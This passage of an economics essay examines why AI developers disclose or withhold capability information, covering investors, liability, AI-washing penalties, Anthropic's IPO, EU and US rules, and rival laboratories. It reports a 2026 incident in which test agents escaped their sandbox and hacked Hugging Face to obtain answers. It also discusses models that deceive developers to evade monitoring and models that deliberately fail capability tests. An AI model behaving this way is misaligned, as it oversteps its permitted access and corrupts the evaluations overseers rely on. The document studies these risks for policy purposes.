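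The more optimistic investors were, the more a company's share price fell when it forecast earnings below analysts' expectations. Each step up the optimism scale took a further 0.64% off the price, but added only 0.28% when the forecast was above expectations. Even so, 31% of the forecasts were below expectations and 12% were above. Managers often disclosed bad news, though Seybert and Yang agreed with Bergman and Roychowdhury that managers gave less guidance overall after optimistic months.

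Seybert and Yang estimate that optimism reduced guidance about 40% more strongly at companies where short-term investors, meaning institutions that trade frequently, held a lot of the shares. These companies also became less likely to forecast earnings below expectations, but no more likely to forecast earnings above them. The condition predicts this pattern if managers care mostly about shareholders who will have sold before the disappointment arrives. Still, companies with many short-term investors generally gave more guidance than others, and the estimates imply that they continued to do so after the most optimistic months, although the gap shrank by more than half.

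### Warning shareholders early

Fear of lawsuits is a common explanation for why managers volunteer bad news. If a share price collapses on the day of an earnings announcement, shareholders can argue that managers knew about the poor results beforehand and hid them. An early warning weakens that argument and spares the managers some embarrassment.

*Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994), the best-known evidence, studied 93 Nasdaq companies from 1981 to 1990. They volunteered information about their earnings only about once for every ten quarterly announcements. Good news tended to come as a figure or range for the whole year's earnings, while bad news tended to be a vague statement about the current quarter. Managers were therefore most open about disappointments that investors would have discovered within weeks. That is consistent with a fear of lawsuits, but it is a weak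 precedent for a developer publishing detailed bad news that might otherwise stay hidden for years.

It is less clear whether early warnings prevent lawsuits. Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found that companies made voluntary disclosures more often in quarters that led to lawsuits than in other quarters. Skinner's explanation was that worse news gives managers more reason to warn shareholders, and it presumably also gives shareholders more reason to sue. A simple comparison can therefore make warnings look useless, or even harmful, when they help.

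A later study by Mergenthaler points the other way. It found that companies that waited until the last few weeks of a quarter to announce a shortfall were 45 times more likely to face shareholder lawsuits than those that announced it early, according to the Spokane Journal of Business. Timing alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Companies that warn late probably differ in other ways, such as having worse news or less control over their accounts. Even so, managers who thought warnings helped had some reason to issue them, since US companies paid more than $15 billion in securities settlements between 1996 and 2005.

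### Liability for harm

Lawsuits over injuries work differently from lawsuits over disappointed expectations. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, Daughety and Reinganum modelled a firm whose product is either safe or risky. The firm can pay to prove whether the product is safe. If it stays silent, most buyers try to infer the product's safety from its price.

Suppose that at a price of p, buyers would take 75 − p units of a safe product or 70 − p units of a risky one, and the products cost 13 and 10 per unit to supply. A firm that has proved its product safe would charge 44 and earn 961. A firm that has a safe product but stays silent has to charge 55 to convince buyers, because a risky firm could profitably copy any lower price. It sells less at 55 and earns 840, so it would pay up to 121 to disclose.

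Suppose 10% of buyers are naive optimists, who assume a product is safe unless the firm discloses otherwise. A risky firm sells more to these buyers, so it has less to gain by imitating a safe one. The safe firm can then lower its price slightly and still convince the other buyers that its product is safe. This raises its profit from staying silent to 853 and reduces the amount it would pay to disclose to 108. If 10% are naive pessimists instead, that amount rises to 122. Optimists therefore weaken even the safe firm's reason to disclose, although they are right about its product. The risky firm prefers to "milk the naive consumers", so it has no reason to disclose.

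Making the firm compensate injured customers does not reverse this result. Compensation raises the cost of a risky product more than that of a safe one. If it raises it enough, the safe product becomes cheaper to supply, and a firm that has a safe product but stays silent shows that it is safe by charging less than it otherwise would. Disclosure would let the firm raise its price, which helps the firm and hurts buyers. If the cost difference is very large, a safe firm can charge its preferred price and buyers will still recognise that its product is safe, so it gains nothing from disclosure. Buyers' optimism never makes safe or risky firms more willing to disclose.

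A firm that must pay for injuries whether or not buyers expected them can't reduce what it owes by warning them. But if buyers' later disappointment would cost a developer money, it can avoid that cost by telling the truth. A law that made developers pay for all the damage their agents caused would encourage them to build safer agents, but might do little to make them explain which tasks the agents can't handle.

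A rule that excused developers from liability if they had disclosed the danger would give them more reason to disclose it. Daughety and Reinganum point out that even the risky firm might then disclose, provided disclosure was cheap enough. But injured customers would bear more of the loss. Many may bear it anyway because they cannot prove what caused the harm, which could be common when AI agents work alongside people and other software.

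### Penalties for exaggerated AI claims

US regulators have mostly acted against companies that exaggerate their AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first such cases with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 in total. PLANADVISER reported that Delphia paid $225,000 of this for claiming between 2019 and 2023 that it used machine learning in its investment recommendations. Delphia had begun collecting data for this purpose but never used the data that way.

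The penalties have since become more serious. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a shift from settlements with companies to parallel civil and criminal charges against individual officers. Sneider (2026), in *AI-Washing Liability*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, has brought at least 12 cases over deceptive AI marketing since 2024. Sneider also reports 53 AI-related shareholder class actions by mid-2025, with filings doubling from year to year and a median settlement of $11.5 million.

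After the change of government in 2025, the SEC still treated exaggerated AI claims as an ordinary target and planned to make AI a focus of its 2026 examinations, according to Donahue, a lawyer who reviewed its public statements that year. This October, its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. Reuters did not identify the companies (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). SEC staff had advised in 2024 that companies need a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, but that advice created no new duties.

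Some cases have little to do with what AI can do. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that the SEC recently sued the operators of a supposed trading platform that took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. The platform's AI trading signals did not exist, so a better capability report would not have helped.

More importantly for disclosure, these cases punish false statements, while the developer in the disappointment condition has said nothing. If customers overrate a model because it writes fluently or a friend recommended it, the developer can profit from their mistake without making any claim the FTC could challenge. Enforcement probably reduces overestimation by discouraging the claims that cause it, but it gives developers much less reason to correct mistakes they did not cause.

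Stricter penalties may even discourage reports. Anything a developer publishes could turn out to be wrong, so stricter penalties add legal review and legal risk to the disclosure cost. In the example with L at 1.5, publishing is worth 10 more than silence before subtracting the cost of the report. The developer publishes when that cost is 5 but stays silent if legal risk raises the cost to 12.

The sums are also small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so a settlement of $11.5 million would equal about an hour and a half of sales. A lawsuit over a large fall in its share price could cost far more, but the public could not buy its shares until this November.

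### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, is dated October 26. The final prospectus followed on November 18, and according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*, the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic now has to file annual and quarterly reports and announce certain major events promptly. It is also liable if its prospectus misstated an important fact or left out one that investors needed, even if nobody meant to deceive them. Unlike the cases over AI washing, these rules penalize some failures to disclose.

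The cost may still be too low to change much. An investor who sues over a prospectus can recover roughly the price paid, capped at the offer price, minus what the shares are now worth. If investors paid 80 for something worth 60, they can claim at most 20. Full repayment would therefore bring L only to 1, where the company breaks even on the overestimate. Many investors never sue, and most cases settle for less than the full loss. For L to exceed 1, the company would also have to lose customers, pay heavy legal fees or find it harder to raise money later. Difficulty raising money would be a real cost for Anthropic because it needs more computing power.

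Anthropic's structure may protect it from the pressure that Seybert and Yang found at companies with many short-term investors. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The company must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its managers can therefore keep their jobs after a fall in the share price that might get managers elsewhere fired, though they may still want to avoid such a fall.

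Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Anthropic warns in the section that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Readers disagree about how candid this is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger to sound as normal as possible.

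Both could be right, because a list of risks has a different purpose from a capability report. In Li, Peitz and Zhao's model, a firm gained nothing by warning of a possible harm without saying how bad it was. Lawsuits change that, since investors will find it harder to accuse a company of hiding a danger it named in its prospectus. A long list of warnings can therefore reduce a company's legal risk if investors are later disappointed, without much changing what they expect. That would weaken the company's reason to publish anything more precise.

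The omission of third-quarter results from parts of Anthropic's draft S-1 attracted attention straight away. Marcus had wondered whether demand for Anthropic's models was weakening, and *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1* (Marcus, 2026) treated the omission as an important clue. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that the company could not have prepared full accounts to the required standard in the 26 days since the quarter ended, and expected the figures in the next version. Revenue had in fact grown 45% in three months, which was slow by Anthropic's standards.

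Marcus took the company's silence as bad news, which is the right inference under the theory of unravelling, but the company had a reasonable excuse for it. A developer may likewise leave a test out of its report because it never ran the test. Doubt about why a company is silent on its earnings lasts a few weeks at most, because a listed company has to report them every quarter, but securities law sets no similar deadline for disclosing what a model cannot do.

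## Regulators who presume high capability

Buyers and investors pay more for a model when they overrate it. A regulator who overrates a model may instead demand more safety testing, tighter security or a later release. The developer bears the cost of these demands, which gives it a reason to correct the overestimate.

### When capability is a burden

Suppose a developer loses 1 unit for each point of capability the regulator believes its model has, and 5 units by filing a report. If the regulator presumes that unreported models have a capability of 80, a silent developer loses 80 and one that reports a capability of q loses q + 5, so every developer with a model below 75 does better by reporting. If the regulator presumes 60, only those with models below 55 do. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, raising the presumption from 60 to 80 therefore raises the share of developers who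 report from 55% to 75%.

The developers of the weakest models now have the most to gain from reporting. If regulators presume a capability of 80, a developer at 20 gains 55 by reporting, while one at 70 gains 5. The developers who stay silent have capabilities between 75 and 100, with an average of 87.5. The presumption still applies only to these developers, and it is too low for most of them, even though it was far too high for the average developer.

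A regulator that works this out will raise its estimate of silent developers' average capability to 87.5. Developers up to 82.5 then report, which raises the average of the rest to 91.25. The process continues until only developers above 90 are silent, so silence becomes a sign of high capability.

The regulator may understand all this and still overrate the silent group by b points. A developer at the threshold, t, then satisfies

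t + c = (t + 100)/2 + b

which gives

t = 100 + 2(b − c)

With a disclosure cost of 5, an overestimate of 5 points by regulators is enough to make every developer report. If regulators underestimate capability by 20 points, only half of developers report, and if they underestimate it by 45, none do. When the audience was buyers, overestimates of 20 and 45 points had these same effects.

Real obligations usually increase in steps. Suppose a regulator imposes duties costing 30 only on models above 70, and presumes that silent developers' models are above that threshold. Developers with models at 69 and 10 would each save 25 by reporting. Presuming a capability of 75 has the same effect as presuming 95, while presuming 65 has no effect. The developer also needs to prove only which side of the threshold its model is on. In *Test Design*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz found that simple pass/fail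 tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A developer that wants to avoid obligations would probably also prefer a pass/fail test, since it reveals little else.

Until recently, high capability brought developers few obligations. Around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht wrote in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that no jurisdiction required a model to achieve specific evaluation results before release. Developers benefited from striking results about dangerous capabilities because these got attention and implied that the model was powerful. A developer in that position has no reason to pay for proof that its model is weak.

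### Presumptions that nobody has to believe

A regulator can presume that an AI system is highly capable without believing that it is. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) introduced the penalty default, a rule that applies when a contract doesn't address an issue and that disadvantages the better-informed party to get it to disclose what it knows.

Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, since the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a miller who would lose an unusual amount from a delay has a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers had to pay for every loss, that miller could keep quiet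 and pay the ordinary rate.

The same approach works with developers. Suppose a regulator correctly believes that the average model has a capability of 50. If it treats every silent developer as average, only developers whose models are below 45 report. If the law requires it to presume 80, three quarters of developers report, even though the regulator's belief about the average is still correct. So how regulators treat silent developers matters more than whether they actually overestimate capabilities.

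Penalty defaults have two drawbacks here. The first developers to report are the least capable, so a moderately high presumption brings in detailed reports about fairly harmless models and none about the most dangerous ones. To hear from a developer at 100, the regulator would have to presume more than 105, which is worse than any real model. (It does at least know which developers to worry about.)

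The other drawback is that the presumption is unfair to developers for whom reporting is expensive. If a report costs a small developer 40 and the presumption is 80, it will report only if its capability is below 40. A small developer at 50 will stay silent and carry 30 points of obligations that it should not have.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act contains a presumption of high capability. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models. These developers must continually assess and reduce those risks, protect their models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

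According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds until the regulated party shows otherwise.

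Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as one with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the burden of proof on the developer, which can meet it mainly by showing that its model does not match the most advanced models. The developer should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and training techniques. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make a highly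 capable model safe. The developer must comply with the extra duties while it waits for an answer, so it cannot gain time by filing a weak case.

This gives a developer with a large but mediocre model a reason to send the Commission unflattering results it might otherwise withhold. A developer with one of the best models has nothing to gain from the procedure, because the presumption is true of its model.

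The presumption may become wrong more often over time. The Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it expects that standard to rise, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. As the best models improve, more models above the threshold should fall short of them, and more developers should have a case for rebuttal. However, developers plan their computing needs in advance, so many will have to notify before training ends, when the only evidence that a model falls short is a forecast.

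Below the threshold, developers have no extra duties by default. Under the guidelines, training compute is essentially the only trigger for notification unless the Commission adopts further criteria, although a modified version of an already powerful model can also count. A developer that achieves high capability with unusually little compute can therefore say nothing and avoid those duties, unless the Commission finds out and designates the model on its own initiative. After six months, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation if there are new reasons to do so.

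It is unclear whether anyone has rebutted the presumption. The European Commission tells developers how to file notifications and requests for reassessment, but it mentions no successful case on its pages on Articles 51 and 52. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it receives or its decisions on them. If a rebuttal succeeded, outsiders might see only that the model was not on the list.

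The rules have been stable. The Commission's pages show the text as of 27 July 2026 and label passages changed by the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. Neither article has such a label, and the threshold is still 10^25.

### Reporting duties in American states

By contrast, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Because the duty depends on what has happened, a regulator who overestimates a model's capabilities receives the same report as one who thinks the model is harmless, at least if the developer obeys the law.

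*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the definition leaves out too much. All three laws use the same four categories of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

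Their test case is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

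Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report this incident. Nobody was injured, it is debatable whether the agents deceived anyone, and a single break-in with limited damage may not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even when a report is mandatory, the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. OpenAI voluntarily gave an account. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't, which is another disadvantage of disclosing.

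The regulator's beliefs matter again when a duty is vague or hard to enforce. A developer deciding whether an incident counts as "deceptive" may well consider what the regulator will assume if it hears nothing. If the regulator takes silence to mean that nothing happened, an unclear duty gives the developer an excuse to stay silent, and doing so does it little harm.

Higher penalties do not necessarily solve this. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must pay damages if they hide an estimate of what their asset is worth. Sellers disclosed less often when damages were larger or they were more likely to get caught, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. Fines paid to a government don't compensate anyone in this way, but they could also reduce disclosure if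 they made regulators more inclined to trust developers who say nothing.

### Proving that a model cannot do something

Low capability is harder for a developer to prove than high capability, although the calculations above assume that both are equally easy. In Grossman's example, a seller of apples can prove that a box holds at least six by taking out six. To prove that it holds at most six, the seller has to let the buyer search the whole box, and nobody knows how to search an AI model that thoroughly.

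*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities can show that a model is able to complete a task but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed with better instructions, tools or further training. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities known as buffer overflows. A later project gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

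A careful regulator will therefore raise a low score to allow for what the test may have missed. If it adds 20 points, reporting a capability of q costs the developer q + 25. Under a presumption of 80, only developers below 55 then gain by reporting, the same cutoff that a presumption of 60 would give without the added points. Doubts about the evidence can thus cancel much of the extra disclosure that overestimation would otherwise bring.

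Deliberately weak testing is a more serious problem. A developer at 90 could put little effort into elicitation and report a score of 60. If the regulator believes the score, the developer pays 65 instead of 80. If the regulator knows that any developer from 60 to 100 could produce the same score, it will assume that developers who report it have an average capability of 80. An honest developer at 60 would then pay 5 for a report that changed nothing. A low score is therefore not a verifiable disclosure, because a developer can produce one by not trying hard.

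Companies have cheated on regulatory tests before. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an AI model with goals of its own could also recognise a test for dangerous abilities and fail it on purpose, without its developer's help.

The EU's procedure is less exposed to this because the presumption is based on training compute. A developer can easily make a model score badly on a chemistry test, but would have to lie about its computing records to hide a large training run. When judging a rebuttal, the Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. Scores that are surprisingly low for a model's size and training are a reason to ask how hard the developer tried to get high ones.

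Regulators can also demand the reasoning behind a low score. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify their assumptions, for example that they have considered every important way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development could not continue if they were inadequate. This is a kind of penalty default, since an unexplained gap in the evidence counts against the developer.

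The proposal is more practical for misuse than for harm a model might cause on its own. To show that criminals could not misuse a model, evaluators only need to be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities. They have an advantage if they can retrain the model or use a version without safety training, provided that nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the claim that a model could not cause harm on its own, because evaluators would have to find the true limit of its abilities.

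### The decision to test

A developer can also avoid a bad result by not testing at all. Suppose it thinks its model's capability is equally likely to be 40 or 80, and an honest test would show which. Each point again costs it 1, and reports are free. The table shows the most the developer would pay for the test. In the last column, the law requires it to report any result it has, but doesn't require it to test.

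| Capability the regulator presumes if it hears nothing | If the developer may withhold the result | If the developer must report the result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | Would refuse a free test |
| 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | 15 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |

A developer that may withhold results can publish a 40 and withhold an 80, so it expects to benefit from testing under any of these presumptions. A duty to report makes testing less attractive because the developer would have to disclose the 80 too. With a presumption of 50, for instance, a developer under this duty expects a test to raise the regulator's estimate to 60 on average, so it would rather not test. A higher presumption makes testing more attractive under both rules, and at 80 the duty to report no longer discourages testing.

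Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; published in a journal in 1985) considers a seller who can test its product for free. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers cannot tell a seller who never tested from one who is hiding a bad result. They therefore treat silence as a bad sign, so the seller tests and reveals whatever it finds. A law that makes sellers disclose any result they have can undo this. Buyers then know that a law-abiding seller who stays silent has not tested, rather than hidden a bad result, so some sellers will choose not to test.

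In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) added the cost of testing, which is rarely free, to the analysis of disclosure. When disclosure is voluntary in their model, firms withhold bad results, because customers can't tell whether a silent firm got bad results or never tested. Mandatory disclosure reveals the bad results but leads firms to run fewer tests. Either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the good results from the extra tests under voluntary disclosure outweigh the bad results that firms withhold. Regulators of dangerous AI capabilities usually need the bad results, so voluntary disclosure is less appealing there than it might be for ordinary products.

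Developers may also suspect that a model is highly capable before they test it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, give the example of a homeowner who suspects water under the house. If the law requires sellers to hand over any survey they have, this owner may avoid hiring a surveyor and hope that buyers treat the house as an average one. A developer who suspects that its model is good at hacking has a similar incentive not to test it. If the developer in the table thought there was a 75% chance that its model's capability was 80, at a presumption of 70 it would pay nothing, instead of 10, for a test whose result it had to report.

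Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a rule that requires disclosure only after the sale. It gives sellers more reason to investigate than a duty to disclose before the sale, but less than a voluntary rule does. An AI equivalent might be regular reports on models already in use. Arnold and Llerena, like METR and other evaluators, point out that regular reporting would also put developers under less pressure to rush their assessments before a launch.

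Disclosure to a regulator may not stay voluntary. Bar-Gill and Porat note that a buyer can always ask a silent seller whether it investigated and found something bad. Unless the law allows the seller to lie, this question makes disclosure mandatory. A regulator with the power to demand truthful answers can ask the same question, and a developer that expects it will hesitate to run the test.

The most direct solution is to require the test as well as the report. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies must report only what their risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for those assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them badly. They recommend minimum requirements, and would let companies combine or anonymise some reports so that no company is worse off for having assessed its risks carefully. A minimum number of tests is easier to specify than a minimum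 level of effort in eliciting a model's capabilities.

### What regulators believe

There is very little direct evidence on whether regulators overestimate or underestimate AI models. The studies of users' errors did not examine regulators separately, and a statutory presumption does not reliably show what officials think. For example, people with accurate beliefs may have chosen the EU's compute threshold out of caution.

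The indirect evidence suggests that regulators tend to underestimate AI capabilities, at least for the most advanced models. Arnold and Llerena describe a major gap between what companies and governments understand about the technology, and expect governments to be "repeatedly surprised" by it. They note that developers often use models internally that are more capable than any they sell, and a regulator who judges by public products will miss these models. Forecasts by experts and the public were also mostly too low, and regulators rely on many of the same sources. Regulators could still overestimate particular models, especially large ones that turned out badly.

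If regulators underestimate the leading models, the developers with the most worrying results gain the most from keeping quiet. If regulators presume a capability of 60, a developer whose model is at 95 can say nothing and avoid the obligations attached to the other 35 points. To disclose, it would have to pay for a report and lose that advantage.

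## One report read by buyers, regulators and rivals

A developer with one of the best models may want customers, but not regulators, to know how capable the model is. This is seldom possible, because regulators can read whatever the developer publishes for customers. Rival developers can read it too, and may work faster once they learn that they are behind.

### Buyers and regulators

Suppose a developer gains a units for every point of capability that buyers believe its model has, and loses k units for every point that regulators believe it has. If it stays silent, both groups assume a capability of m. A public report costs c and shows everyone the true capability, q. The developer publishes when

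(a − k)(q − m) > c

If a is 1, k is 0.4 and a report costs 6, each point of believed capability is worth a net 0.6, so a model's capability has to be more than 10 points above m to justify a report. Developers with models above 70 therefore publish when m is 60, but only those with models above 90 publish when m rises to 80.

Swapping the two weights, so that regulators matter more than buyers, makes believed capability a net burden, as it was when only a regulator read the report. Developers now publish if their capability is more than 10 points below m, so below 50 when m is 60 and below 70 when m is 80. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this 20-point rise in m raises disclosure from 50% to 70%. When buyers matter more, the same rise cuts disclosure from 30% to 10%.

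When the two audiences matter about equally, hardly anyone publishes. With a at 1 and k at 0.9, a report is worth 0.1 for each point by which the model beats m, so the model would have to beat m by more than 60 points for the report to cover its cost. If m is 60, no model is good enough. Outsiders could learn very little from silence in such a market, because strong and weak developers would be silent for the same reason.

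Buyers and regulators may also hold different beliefs. If buyers assume m and regulators assume r, the developer publishes when

a(q − m) − k(q − r) > c

| What each group assumes about a silent developer | Who publishes if buyers matter more (a = 1, k = 0.4) | Who publishes if regulators matter more (a = 0.4, k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both assume 60 | Above 70 | Below 50 |
| Both assume 80 | Above 90 | Below 70 |
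| Buyers assume 80, regulators 60 | Nobody | Below 37 |
| Buyers assume 60, regulators 80 | Above 57 | Below 83 |

Fewer developers publish when only buyers raise their estimate of a model, and more publish when only regulators do, whichever audience matters more. If both misjudge the model in the same direction, the effect on disclosure depends on which audience matters more. Disclosure is lowest when buyers overrate a model and regulators underrate it. This may be fairly common, since users tend to trust chatbots' answers too much and regulators probably underestimate the leading models.

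When abilities go together, a developer can't easily avoid the trade-off by reporting only those that customers pay for, such as coding, and leaving out those that worry officials, such as hacking. Anthropic attributed one model's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so an official who saw only a very high coding score could guess that the model was also good at hacking.

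### Warnings that rivals can read

So far, rivals have appeared as price competitors or as part of the disclosure cost. But how much a developer's report helps them depends on what they conclude from it. *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) models a firm whose report reaches both investors and an opponent, who then decides whether to act against the firm. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Haotian Ding, 2026) builds on this idea to study warnings about dangerous AI.

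In Haotian Ding's model, a laboratory tests its AI and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it does, it can publish a warning, and defenders will take precautions such as patching vulnerable software. The warning proves that the danger exists and contains nothing else about the model. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival that reads the warning will suspect that the laboratory is ahead and may start its own next training run sooner. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead, so it loses more when a rival speeds up.

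In the paper's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, compared with 10% of those that find none. Issuing a warning adds 4 to a laboratory's payoff, and preparing one subtracts anywhere from 0 to 12. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. Accelerating adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Once a danger is confirmed, accelerating also subtracts 6, so the rival accelerates only if there is at least a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced.

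If the rival never accelerated after a warning, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones and the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, more advanced laboratories would keep quiet, their share of warnings would fall to 44%, and the rival would no longer want to accelerate. The rival therefore accelerates after 61% of warnings, which keeps the advanced share at exactly 60%, where it is indifferent. Among laboratories with evidence of danger, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the less advanced ones publish it. Given the same evidence, a laboratory that would have to spend 3 on its warning publishes only if it is less advanced.

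A government could get more warnings by paying for them, but the rival would accelerate more often. If the payment raises the value of a warning from 4 to 7, a third of advanced laboratories and half of the others issue warnings, and the rival accelerates every time. An accident is then more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Smaller payments can reduce the risk, but someone who studied only the published warnings would struggle to judge whether a payment was too large, because the share of warnings that comes from advanced laboratories stays at 60% until the value of a warning passes 6.6, even as the rival accelerates more often.

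All of this assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to warn than the others.

Haotian Ding also assumes that the rival's beliefs are right on average. Changing those beliefs in the example shows that overestimation by rivals can reduce or increase disclosure. Suppose the rival thinks that 80% of laboratories that find a danger are advanced, when the true figure is 70%, and the laboratories know this. The rival will accelerate after 95% of warnings, and the share of advanced laboratories that warn will fall from 18% to just under 10%. Now suppose the rival reads warnings correctly but thinks a silent laboratory has a 40% chance of being advanced, about double the true figure. It will accelerate whether or not a laboratory warns, so warning no longer puts anyone's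 lead at risk, and a third of both kinds of laboratory publish.

Some evidence suggests that AI developers react to signs of progress elsewhere. OpenAI says, in an account cited by Haotian Ding, that it began working on the Navier-Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours that someone outside the company had made a breakthrough. But developers may learn little from most capability reports. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 essay, argues that the people pushing hardest for progress already have a good sense of what models can do, so reports mainly inform everyone else. Its "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI progress. This argument is weaker for unreleased models, because rivals cannot try them.

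Letting rivals know how their capabilities compare may not even be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled a technology race in which competitors can cut corners on safety to go faster. A competitor that overestimates its rival may wrongly think it is behind and take needless risks, which public information would prevent. But competitors who learn that they are nearly level can both be tempted to cut corners for a small edge. The outcome depends on how reliably the more capable competitor wins. If luck decides the race, nobody cuts corners, whatever they know. As capability matters more, the race is at first most dangerous when competitors keep their capabilities private. It becomes most dangerous with public knowledge only when the more capable side is very likely to win.

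### Reporting in confidence

A laboratory could keep a warning from rivals by giving it only to the people who need it. Haotian Ding adds to the example a confidential channel that rivals cannot see but that reaches fewer defenders. A report through this channel is worth 3.75 to the laboratory, compared with 4 for a public warning. With this channel available, the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61%.

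The drop is so large because an advanced laboratory loses only 0.25 by reporting in confidence but would lose 3 if the rival accelerated. If the rival accelerated after more than one in twelve public warnings, every advanced laboratory would switch to the confidential channel. Only less advanced laboratories would then warn publicly, and the rival would gain nothing by reacting to them. The share of advanced laboratories that warn somebody rises from 18% to 31%, and about a third of those that warn use the confidential channel. The reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as before.

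A confidential channel has a drawback when buyers overestimate a model, because the developer can use it to correct only the overestimate that hurts it, which is the regulator's. In the market where a is 1, k is 0.4, a report costs 6 and everyone assumes a capability of 60, no developer below 60 would publish. But if the regulator accepts confidential reports, every developer below 45 gains by filing one, because the report lightens its obligations while its customers still assume 60.

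Confidential channels also need someone to receive the reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) found that the US government had no clear office to receive voluntary reports about AI capabilities. Employees and contracted evaluators had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Developers and evaluators had no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding was. People who distrust the official channel may go public too soon, which can alert attackers.

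The channel must also protect confidential information from both developers and evaluators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers have reason to hide from outside evaluators, including a model's architecture, training methods and safeguards. Advances in architecture and training are especially valuable to rivals, who could use them to reach the same performance with less computing power. Evaluators need to keep their test questions private because a developer could train its model on them. A confidential report that leaks is worse for the laboratory that sent it than a public warning, because rivals learn just as much and fewer defenders benefit.

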